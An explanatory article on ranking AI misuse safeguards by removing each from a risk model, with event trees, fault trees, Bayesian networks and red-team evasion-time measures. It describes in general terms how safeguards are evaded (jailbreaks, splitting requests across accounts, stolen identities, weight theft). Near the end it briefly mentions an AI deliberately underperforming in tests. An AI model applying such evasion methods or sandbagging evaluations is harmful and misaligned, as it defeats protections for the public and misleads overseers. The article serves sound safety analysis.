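# Ranking safeguards against AI misuse by removing each one from a risk model

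## What are the safeguards, and why imagine each one gone?

AI misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or to make a toxin. A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside the AI service, that makes misuse less likely to succeed. Developers of the most capable systems use several safeguards at once and want to know how much each one contributes. One way to find out is to build a model of the risk, remove a safeguard from it, and see how much the estimated harm rises.

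Safeguards are removed in a risk model because nobody can responsibly remove real ones to measure their effect. The harms are very large, so a developer who switched off a live safeguard to see what happened would be putting other people at risk. Such harms are also rare, so there are too few past cases to compare.

### The kinds of safeguard

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training. Developers show the model many examples of dangerous requests being refused and reward it for answers that human raters judge safe. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists refusal training and automated monitoring as the techniques in common use. Refusal training changes the model's behavior but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a user who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") can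 still get the answer, and a user with the means to retrain the model can remove the refusals altogether. Some developers therefore also filter dangerous material out of the training data, though this is hard to do without losing useful biology.

Classifiers are separate programs that score the text going into the model and the text coming out. The response to a flagged request varies. When classifiers flag a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable, a weaker model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this rerouting in June. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that by November, Anthropic was sending blocked cybersecurity requests to one older model and blocked biology requests to another. An attacker can try to evade classifiers by splitting a dangerous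 question into harmless-looking pieces, or by spreading the pieces over several accounts. Classifiers also stop honest users, since Fable's block most biology research tasks regardless of who is asking.

Identity checks and account bans target the user rather than the text. A developer can require proof of identity for certain functions, watch an account's behaviour over weeks, and close the account if it shows a suspicious pattern. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Identity checks can also give trusted users more access. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting may use Claude Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but looser safeguards. People can pass identity checks with stolen identities,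 and a banned user can return under another name.

Bounties and patching work indirectly, by lowering the failure probability of the other safeguards, which is the chance that a safeguard does not stop an attempt it faces. A developer pays outsiders for each jailbreak they report, or engages a red team (a group that tests safeguards by trying to get past them), and then closes the holes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes internal and external jailbreak testing and repair, with repeat tests to make sure that old jailbreaks stay closed. Patching is awkward to remove from a risk model because the modeller has to represent its absence by letting the refusals and classifiers get worse.

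Other safeguards are outside AI developers' control. Firms that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening catches attackers when they try to turn a digital design into a physical substance, regardless of which company's AI they used or whether they used AI at all. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that the law did not require such screening and that some firms did not do it.

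### Why release now rests on them

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards prevent their misuse. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes how the industry moved from the first argument to the second in mid-2025. In June, OpenAI warned that its coming models might enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous biological agents (Fortune, 2025). By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The post found decent published evidence for the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI, almost no information from Google DeepMind, and doubtful claims from xAI, whose model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin gas.

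In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own framework. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold for this level in two ways, one of which is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's rules require safeguards at this level even when only its own staff use the model.

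Anthropic uses a threshold called CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model in the same class and says the company is deploying it with expanded biological safeguards. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that Fable's strong safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". Without them, the same model goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

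Developers make these judgements about their own models, and outsiders have questioned how they reach them. Anthropic says its models fall short of the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees for the November model but complains that nobody knows what test result would have changed the verdict. MCNAIR, reviewing the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. If the developers have underestimated their models, the safeguards matter more than the system cards suggest.

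Developers keep adjusting their safeguards. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor (about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology), and it says the protection is as robust as before. With Opus 5.5, it temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks and accepted more false alarms while it works on the classifiers. Every such decision depends on a view of how much one safeguard adds to the rest, and a ranking makes that view explicit so that others can check it.

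### Four ideas from probability

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. If a bus is late on one morning in ten, the probability of a late bus is 0.1.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. On snowy mornings the same bus might be late six times in ten, so the probability of a late bus given snow is 0.6. A safeguard's failure probability is also conditional, because it covers only the attempts that reach that safeguard. An output classifier has to catch only the replies that the model did not refuse to write, and the people who obtained them are probably better than average at disguising a request. A test on ordinary dangerous questions may therefore overstate how well the classifier works.

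Two events are independent if learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose the commuter transfers from the bus to a train, which is also late one morning in ten. If the delays are independent, both happen on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of mornings, or one in a hundred. But snow delays both buses and trains. If the train is late on half of the mornings when the bus is late, both are late on 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of mornings, or one in twenty. That is five times as often as if the delays were independent, even though the bus and the train are each still late one morning in ten.

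Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, with the results added together. A cyclist with a 2% chance each year of losing a £500 bicycle has an expected loss of £10 a year, though she will never lose exactly £10. The figure is useful because it puts rare disasters and frequent small losses on one scale. It rises when someone removes a safeguard from a risk model. The expected yearly harm that remains with all safeguards in place is the residual risk.

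### Why developers use layers

Every safeguard described above has a known way round it. The usual answer is to stack them, so that one layer catches what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an attempt gets through only where the holes line up. The slices cover training, the deployed product, monitoring after release and, last, society's ability to resist and recover from harm.

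The stack works best when its layers check different things. Suppose someone wants to make a pathogen with an AI system's help. Refusal training responds to how the request sounds, while an output classifier scores the answer, however innocently the question was put. Account monitoring can detect a pattern over a month of messages, even if no single message was alarming. The DNA firm sees only a sequence and a customer, not the conversations, so a clever prompt doesn't help against its screening. A trick that beats one layer may not beat the next, and if the failures are independent, their small probabilities multiply as they did for the bus and the train.

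The Frontier Model Forum gives another reason to layer safeguards. Developers may have misjudged the danger or the strength of a safeguard, and a second layer offers protection if the first is weaker than they thought.

However, layering safeguards makes each one harder to judge. When OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks, it attacks the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, and it notes that the result measures only one layer. A jailbreak that works in such a test may fail against the full service. Ranking safeguards by removal also requires knowing how much harm the model's refusals prevent that the classifiers would have let through, and the test does not measure this.

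### Three questions that sound alike

"Which safeguard matters most?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ. For example, a public swimming pool might have two lifeguards who watch the same water all day, a locked gate that keeps children out at night, and an underwater alarm whose battery went flat last year.

A safeguard's removal effect is the rise in expected harm when it is removed and the rest stay. At a swimming pool with a gate and two lifeguards, the gate has the largest removal effect because nothing else protects anyone at night. If one lifeguard goes home, the other still sees nearly everything, so each lifeguard looks almost dispensable by this measure.

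The alarm is probably the safeguard most worth improving. Removing it now would make no difference because it does nothing, but a new battery costs only a few pounds and would add a second layer of protection at night. The gate can hardly be improved.

If most people swim by day, the two lifeguards together deserve the most credit for the pool's present safety. Crediting them requires some rule for dividing a joint achievement, because removing either one alone barely raises the risk while the other is still on duty. A manager who read the removal ranking as a ranking of credit might dismiss both.

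Refusal training and an output classifier guard the same conversation, so removing either one from the model may change little because the other is still there. Removing DNA screening would change little for an attacker who can find a firm that does not screen, though extending it to every firm might change a lot. Whether either example holds depends on the numbers. Imagining a safeguard gone shows only how much it contributes now, while a developer with a budget to spend usually wants to know how much improving it would help.

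### What makes the ranking difficult

A single event can defeat several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The clearest case is theft of the model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, with no classifier and no account to ban, and can train away its refusals. The theft defeats every safeguard inside the service but does not affect the DNA firm's screening. Removing safeguards from a risk model one at a time will not reveal this kind of failure.

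Attackers also respond to safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outright refusals may push malicious users to vary their methods, which makes them harder to detect, or to switch to another model, which is called displacement. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* goes further and argues that a developer need only keep its model from adding to the help attackers can already get from models that are freely downloadable, weakly guarded or stolen. If that is right, the removal effect of any one company's safeguards is limited by the help available from other models, and that limit changes whenever a competitor releases a new one.

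The measurements are also poor. Bengio and colleagues find important gaps in the evidence on how safeguards perform in real use, partly because models change too fast to evaluate the safeguards under realistic conditions. A developer can count the requests its classifiers block, but not the dangerous ones they miss. From the count alone, it can't tell whether a 55% fall in blocks means that the classifiers are stopping fewer harmless requests or missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5, which is reassuring to the extent that the search was thorough, but doesn't give the probability of failure. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, saying that measuring how well they withstand new kinds of attack is still a research problem.

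## How does a scenario tree turn safeguards into an estimate of overall risk?

A risk model breaks the path from an attacker's first attempt to the final harm into steps, because people can estimate a single step more easily than a whole catastrophe. A scenario is one such sequence, with a probability for each step. The expected yearly harm from a scenario is:

attempts per year × probability of passing every step × harm per success

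An analyst works this out for each scenario and adds up the results.

In an invented example, someone tries to use an AI assistant to cause serious harm 20 times a year. With the assistant's full help, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm, where a unit could be a life or a million pounds. With no safeguards, the expected harm is 20 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1,000 units a year.

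The 1,000 units are harm above what would occur without the assistant, so they exclude the harm some attackers would cause using only textbooks and a search engine. An attempt that a safeguard stops therefore counts as zero harm, even if the attacker carries on without help.

Now the developer adds three safeguards. Safeguard A, a classifier that screens requests, fails on 20% of the attempts it faces. Safeguard B, a classifier that screens responses, fails on 10%. Safeguard C, a set of account checks, fails on 50%. If the three fail independently, the fraction of attempts that get past all of them is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the residual risk is 1% of 1,000, or 10 units a year.

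### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an attempt and runs forward. At each safeguard it splits into two branches, one for the attempts that the safeguard stops and one for those that continue. In the example, the continuing branches look like this:

| Point in the tree | Chance of getting here from the previous point | Attempts per year that get here |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt begins | – | 20 |
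| Past A (request classifier) | 0.2 | 4 |
| Past B (response classifier) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Past C (account checks) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attack succeeds | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last row means one success a century on average, so nearly every year has no harm and a rare year has 1,000 units. The table is a poor guide to how much each safeguard contributes, because the number of attempts each one stops depends on their order. A stops 16 of the 20 attempts and B stops only 3.6, but if B came first, it would stop 18 and A would stop 1.6.

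A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its causes. When several events must all happen, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. In the example, the attacker must get past A, B and C and then carry out the attack. When any one of several events is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. Suppose the account checks, C, can fail in two independent ways: a stolen identity works on 0.2 of attempts, and spreading the work over several accounts works on 0.375. The analyst multiplies the chances that each method fails and subtracts the result from one, so C's failure probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Adding 0.2 and 0.375 would double-count the attempts on which both methods work.

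A finished fault tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that can produce the harm. If A, B and C are the only obstacles, every cut set includes the failure of both classifiers. If the analyst adds theft of the model's weights, the tree gains a much smaller cut set, because the harm then requires only the theft and a successful attack.

Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree gives the probability that each safeguard in the sequence fails (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of these methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

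### The independence rule in chemical plants

In the 1990s chemical engineers developed a simpler procedure called layers of protection analysis. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time and estimates how often the cause arises (the initiating frequency). Each protective layer has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. The analyst multiplies the initiating frequency by these probabilities and compares the result with a target. After the Buncefield incident, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, published *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, which covers the method's use for fuel tanks that overflow.

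Suppose a tank's level gauge sticks once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm and the operator who answers it together fail 10% of the time, and an automatic shut-off valve fails 1% of the time. The tank should then overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once every 10,000 years.

Under this procedure, the analyst gives a layer credit only if it is independent of the cause and of the other layers, and engineers can check how well it works. If the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, it won't sound when the gauge sticks, so the analyst gives it no credit and the estimate rises to one overflow in 1,000 years.

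The AI example has the same form, with 20 attempts a year as the initiating frequency. Account checks can reasonably be treated as independent of the classifiers, since they look at the user rather than the text. The case for treating the two classifiers as independent of each other is weaker. If one team trained both on the same examples of dangerous text, a request in coded language might get past A and draw a coded answer that gets past B. A strict analyst would credit only one of them. This is prudent for showing that a system is safe enough, but it works badly for ranking safeguards, because it gives no value to a classifier that may catch most of what the other misses.

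A fixed probability of failure also suits a gauge better than a classifier, because attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing messages. An attacker whose first hundred attempts fail will use those failures to design the next one, so an analyst who gives every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

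### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published a detailed six-step procedure for building such models and tried it on AI-assisted cyberattacks (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. In the cyber example, the categories give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team drops the implausible ones (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded defence targets) and favours those with historical precedent, but keeps a few novel ones for variety.

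The team then breaks each scenario into four quantities: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt passes every step, and the damage from a success. The 20 attempts in the running example combine the first two. SaferAI estimates them separately because AI could lead new people to attack and could also let existing attackers work faster. The team divides an attack into smaller steps until an expert can estimate the chance of passing each one. Finer steps show where an attack is hardest, but experts may imagine different routes through them, and their combined estimates may then not describe a coherent attack.

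The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. The team uses historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an outside expert reviews the estimate. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. For one step in the scenario, the team had raised the best guess from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and the team had warned him that some values might be false.

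Next the team chooses indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring models. Red-team exercises and studies of people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they cost more and go out of date with each new model. A benchmark is useful only while the best models still fail many of its tasks, because models that solve nearly all of them get similar scores.

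In the fifth step, experts turn benchmark results into estimates of risk. They imagine a model that can reliably solve a given task but nothing harder, and estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal group with full access to it could write a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a three-point estimate (a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess) and states how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. They do this for about five levels of ability. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried using language models as experts.

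The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer fits a curve to each three-point estimate, draws one value at random from every curve and calculates the total harm. Repeating this many times gives a range of totals, which allows claims such as "a 90% chance that yearly damage exceeds this amount". In the running example, suppose the experts think B's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. The average failure probability is still 0.1 and the average residual risk 10 units, but half the draws give 2 units and the other half give 18.

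This range reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages, but not chance variation from year to year or the rare attack that does far more damage than usual. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total where such attacks matter, and they recommend modelling them separately.

### Where a safeguard enters

The experts' estimates assume full access to the AI system, as in the running example with no safeguards. A safeguard can change any part of the calculation. Classifiers and account checks add steps between an attacker's attempt and the AI's help. A developer known for reporting offenders to the police might face fewer attempts. DNA screening comes later and lowers the chance that an attacker with good instructions can carry them out, while vaccines or backup copies of data reduce the harm from a successful attack. Some models instead measure how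 long each step takes the attacker.

Touzet and colleagues describe a bow-tie diagram that shows all these safeguards together. It has a critical event in the middle, a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. Safeguards that prevent the event go on the left, and those that limit the damage go on the right. In a model of misuse, the critical event might be an attacker obtaining usable instructions.

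An analyst can remove a safeguard from the model only if it has a separate entry. Suppose an expert gives an attacker a 30% chance of passing some step, with the usual defences in mind. The 30% already includes the effect of those defences, so removing one requires a new estimate from the expert. SaferAI also advises modellers to avoid steps whose failures duplicate those of earlier steps, so that they don't count an obstacle twice. This improves the total, but it could hide overlapping safeguards, which most need separate entries because they are the hardest to rank.

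### How a network represents linked failures

Multiplying the failure probabilities of A and B treats all attackers as equally good at evasion. A Bayesian network can avoid this assumption. In this kind of diagram, arrows connect each event to the things that influence it, and a table gives the event's probability for every combination of those influences. SaferAI uses a Bayesian network for the whole model, with pieces of event and fault trees inside it.

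Suppose that one attempt in five comes from a skilled attacker. Skilled attackers can get past A on 0.6 of attempts and past B on 0.3. For everyone else, the figures are 0.1 and 0.05. A red team that tested each classifier alone against this mix of attackers would still find that A fails on 0.2 of attempts and B on 0.1. But the chance of getting past both is now:

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04

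Classifiers A and B both fail on 0.04 of attempts, twice the 0.02 given by multiplying their separate failure rates. A lets through a disproportionate number of skilled attackers, so B fails on 0.2 of the attempts that reach it. If skill makes no difference to C, the residual risk doubles from 10 to 20 units. The network represents this dependence with a "common parent", a node for skill with arrows to both classifiers. A tree with one fixed number per safeguard can't represent it unless the analyst draws a separate tree for each kind of attacker.

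The drawback is having to estimate many more numbers. Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairs of quantities that might be linked in a model with five quantities, and 45 in a model with ten. An event with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table of 1,024 rows. Most current models avoid this work by assuming the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this "rarely justified", partly because AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

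SaferAI's model represents only some of the links between factors. It can represent a shared cause as a common parent, but it doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, even though more people would presumably attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so modeling an attacker's response to a safeguard, and then the developer's response to the attacker, requires an extended network or a different kind of model.

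### When the total is wrong

Nuclear engineers argued about the reliability of such totals in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study combined the probabilities of a vast number of component failures into an overall accident risk. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an official, supported the idea but wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how". Critics later attacked the study's data, calculations and limited peer review.

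Harold Lewis, who led the official review, explained its conclusions on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. His group commended the study's method and had no reason to think its risk estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress that January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and called the study's peer review inadequate. According to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the commission also said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. An industry report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, defended the figures as probably pessimistic and said they could be too optimistic by less than a factor of four.

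AI misuse is harder to model than a reactor because nobody has a complete list of the ways it can happen. Suppose the running example has one more attempt a year, by a route that the analyst overlooked and that avoids all three safeguards. This adds 1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. Without safeguards, the true total would be 1,050 units instead of the estimated 1,000, a small error. With all three safeguards, it would be 60 instead of 10. As safeguards on the known routes improve, the unknown routes account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

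Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current methods give only lower bounds for this reason. An analyst can allow for overlooked causes by adding a "leak term", which gives the harm some probability even when none of the listed causes occurs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their list of routes is incomplete, but set this term to zero for simplicity.

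The overlooked route in the example does not affect the comparison between A, B and C, because it adds the same 50 units whichever of them the analyst removes. Overlooking a route that one of the three could block would affect the comparison. For example, a model undervalues C if it omits attackers whom only the account checks would catch.

An error in the number of attempts can also leave the safeguards in the same order. If the true number is 200 a year instead of 20, every total in the example is ten times as high. With several scenarios, such an error can change the order, because the number of attempts determines how much weight each scenario gets. An analyst who overestimates the number of attempted cyberattacks relative to biological attacks will tend to favour the safeguards that work best against cyberattacks.

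Murray and colleagues identify another error that could affect every scenario at once. If evaluators fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly in tests, the risk estimates would all be too low. The team expects a model that included this possibility to depend on it more than on any other quantity.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can still be useful for comparison when its total is unreliable. Two models could give very different figures for yearly damage but agree on which safeguard reduces it most. A regulator who wants to know whether the risk is below a legal limit needs a trustworthy total, or one that errs on the high side, but a developer choosing between safeguards may need only the ranking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) similarly advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers in *Toward Quantitative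 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and offer the comparisons instead. However, agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share a doubtful assumption, such as that the classifiers are independent, because the same mistake may produce the same ranking in both.

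## What if safeguards cost attackers time instead of blocking them?

In an event tree, a safeguard either stops an attempt or lets it through, but an attacker can usually try again after a refusal. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on more than 30 AI systems. In every system whose safeguards they attacked, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests. All those safeguards therefore had a failure probability of 1 against an expert with enough time. But an expert took 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards, and more than 7 hours to get past those of another system released six months later.

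A safeguard's evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get past it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a risk model around this cost. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The risk in this model depends on how many of them give up before they succeed.

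### The equations

The model needs these inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from each success
- f_T(t), the distribution of patience, which describes how likely an attacker is to spend a total of t days before stopping
- p_none(t) and p_pre(t), the chance of success after t days of work, with no assistant and with an unguarded one
- Q, the number of dangerous requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded assistant
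- E(r), the evasion cost, here the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards

Experts on the threat estimate the attempts, the damage, the patience and p_none. They use tests of the assistant's abilities to estimate p_pre and Q, and a red team measures E(r). The expected yearly harm with no assistant is then:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral takes each possible length of patience, multiplies its probability by the chance of succeeding in that time, and adds up the results. This gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. For the guarded assistant, the analyst uses p_post(t), the chance of success after t days with the safeguards in place:

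R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The difference, U = R_post − R_none, is the harm the guarded assistant adds. It corresponds to the residual risk in the running example, which also excludes the harm attackers would cause without the assistant.

One more equation connects the safeguards to p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a project needs answers to r = 60 requests and the attacker makes Q = 3 requests a day. With an unguarded assistant, that takes r/Q = 20 days. If getting the 60 requests past the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker's chance of success after 50 days with the guarded assistant equals the chance after 20 days with the unguarded one. This delay reduces harm only if some attackers give up before they finish.

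To remove a safeguard, the analyst replaces E(r) with the delay that the remaining safeguards cause and recalculates U. R_none is the same whichever safeguard is removed, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

### Measuring the delay

The red team in the safety case works through a set of dangerous requests that experts have chosen to represent the path to harm. The developer scores each answer the testers obtain on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). It then plots a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent, combines the curves, and extends them to estimate E(r). The testers should be more skilled than a novice, earn more when they succeed, and own no shares in the company. They may also take the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. All of this should make the measured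 delay shorter than a novice's and so lead the model to overstate the risk.

The time needed to evade a safeguard depends on the type of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of Clymer's co-authors, reported about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The same safeguards might therefore rank high in a model of biological attacks and low in a model of cyberattacks.

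*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures the cost in money, again by model and by type of misuse. Where the testers found no universal jailbreak, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one. A lower bound is useful for arguing that a system is safe, but much less useful for ranking safeguards. If one safeguard takes at least 100 hours to beat and another takes at least 200, the first could still take longer.

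An expert's 7 hours may be a small delay in a project that lasts weeks. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer but gives no figure. The total delay also depends on whether the attacker has to spend that time once or repeatedly. If a universal jailbreak keeps working, the attacker can reuse it for every later request, so E(r) jumps at the beginning and then stays flat. Clymer's imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to close the holes it has found. In this model, patching adds delay because it can force the attacker to get past the other safeguards again.

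How long a safeguard delays attackers can also change, so a ranking based on last year's measurements may already be out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites some evidence that getting round safeguards is taking less effort relative to building and maintaining them.

### The same delays with different attackers

In the earlier example of the 20-day project, suppose one safeguard adds 10 days and another adds 20. If the delays are additive and everyone who finishes has the same chance of success, expected harm is proportional to the share of attackers who finish.

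First suppose that attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. An attacker who is still working is then equally likely to give up each day, however long the project has taken. The share of attackers who last at least t days is e^(−t/30). The table compares this with two cases in which all attackers have the same patience.

| Safeguards in place | Days needed | Share who finish, exponential patience | Share who finish, all quit at 45 days | Share who finish, all quit at 25 days |
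|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 20-day delay | 40 | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the 10-day delay | 30 | 0.37 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |

With exponential patience, removing the 20-day delay raises the share of attackers who get through by 0.18 and removing the 10-day delay raises it by 0.07, so the longer delay ranks first. If every attacker quits at 45 days, the two delays tie because removing either one lets everyone through. They also tie if every attacker quits at 25 days, because removing either one changes nothing. Removing both would then let everyone through, but an analyst who tried only single removals might conclude that both safeguards were useless.

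If attackers' patience is exponentially distributed, delays multiply in the same way as failure probabilities in the event tree. A 10-day delay lets through 0.72 of the attackers who would otherwise finish, a 20-day delay lets through 0.51, and 0.51 × 0.72 × 0.51 gives the 0.19 in the table. A model with a fixed failure probability for each safeguard can therefore describe delays correctly, but only if attackers give up at a steady rate. It can be badly wrong when they have a deadline or a fixed budget.

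However patient attackers are, the 10-day delay can't rank above the 20-day one, because removing the longer delay always leaves the shorter project. But patience can change the ranking if there is a third safeguard that blocks half of all attempts, however long the attacker is willing to wait. Removing that safeguard always doubles the harm. If patience is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, removing the 20-day delay multiplies the harm by 1.95, so the blocking safeguard ranks slightly higher. If the mean is 20 days, removing the 20-day delay multiplies the harm by 2.7, so that delay ranks higher. If every attacker is willing to work for 60 days, only the blocking safeguard reduces harm.

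These changes come entirely from the distribution of attackers' patience and don't require any correlation between the safeguards. That distribution is one of the hardest inputs to check because it rests on experts' guesses about people who have mostly never been caught or counted. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer who uses it to rank safeguards should at least try several distributions, including one with a sharp cut-off.

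### Testing account bans separately

A red team that keeps losing its accounts to bans spends less time on the other safeguards, and its results vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest two tests. In the main one, the developer bans nobody but tells the testers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate red team determines the size of that penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, while experts account for methods that would be illegal for testers to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about the same work, explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so developers can test the parts and combine the results.

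Suppose the classifiers delay an attacker by 10 days in the main test, and the developer would have issued 10 bans in that time. If the other team finds that each ban adds two days, the bans add 20 days and the total delay is 30 days.

This addition assumes that each ban adds the same two days regardless of the other safeguards. It partly allows for interaction, because the testers know about the penalty and will try to avoid it, as real attackers would. But the number of bans comes from a test with the classifiers switched on, and in the safety case the classifiers log suspicious requests. If the analyst removes the bans, subtracting 20 days is reasonable and the project takes 30. If the analyst removes the classifiers and nothing else flags suspicious requests, the bans stop too, so the project takes 20 days instead of the 40 that simple subtraction gives.

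If attackers' patience is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, removing the bans lets 37% of them finish, and removing the classifiers lets 51% finish. The classifiers therefore rank first, even though they account for only 10 of the 30 days of delay. To find this out, the developer would have to repeat the main test without the classifiers. The published procedure, which aims to measure the total delay, doesn't require that extra test.

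### When the delay suddenly disappears

Attackers don't always have to find a jailbreak themselves. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the safeguards can fail for many attackers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with a program that starts misuse attempts at random times, makes the safeguards collapse on a chosen date, and tracks how the yearly risk changes over many runs.

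If the safeguards collapse while an attacker is partway through a project, the program finds the point at which an attacker with an unguarded assistant would have had the same chance of success, and continues from there. Suppose the safeguards slow the 50-day project evenly. An attacker on day 25 has made as much progress as an unguarded attacker on day 10. If the safeguards collapse that day, the rest of the work takes 10 days instead of 25.

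In the published example, the risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the collapse. The developer promises to respond within one month of seeing the risk rise, so it has about two months to notice. These figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues say they chose the one-month response time arbitrarily. The three-month delay depends on harmful projects being slow. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause the harm in a few days, a response after a month would be far too late, and the paper leaves such cases as an open problem. The simulation also assumes the collapse doesn't change the rate of attempts, although news of a working jailbreak could easily attract more people.

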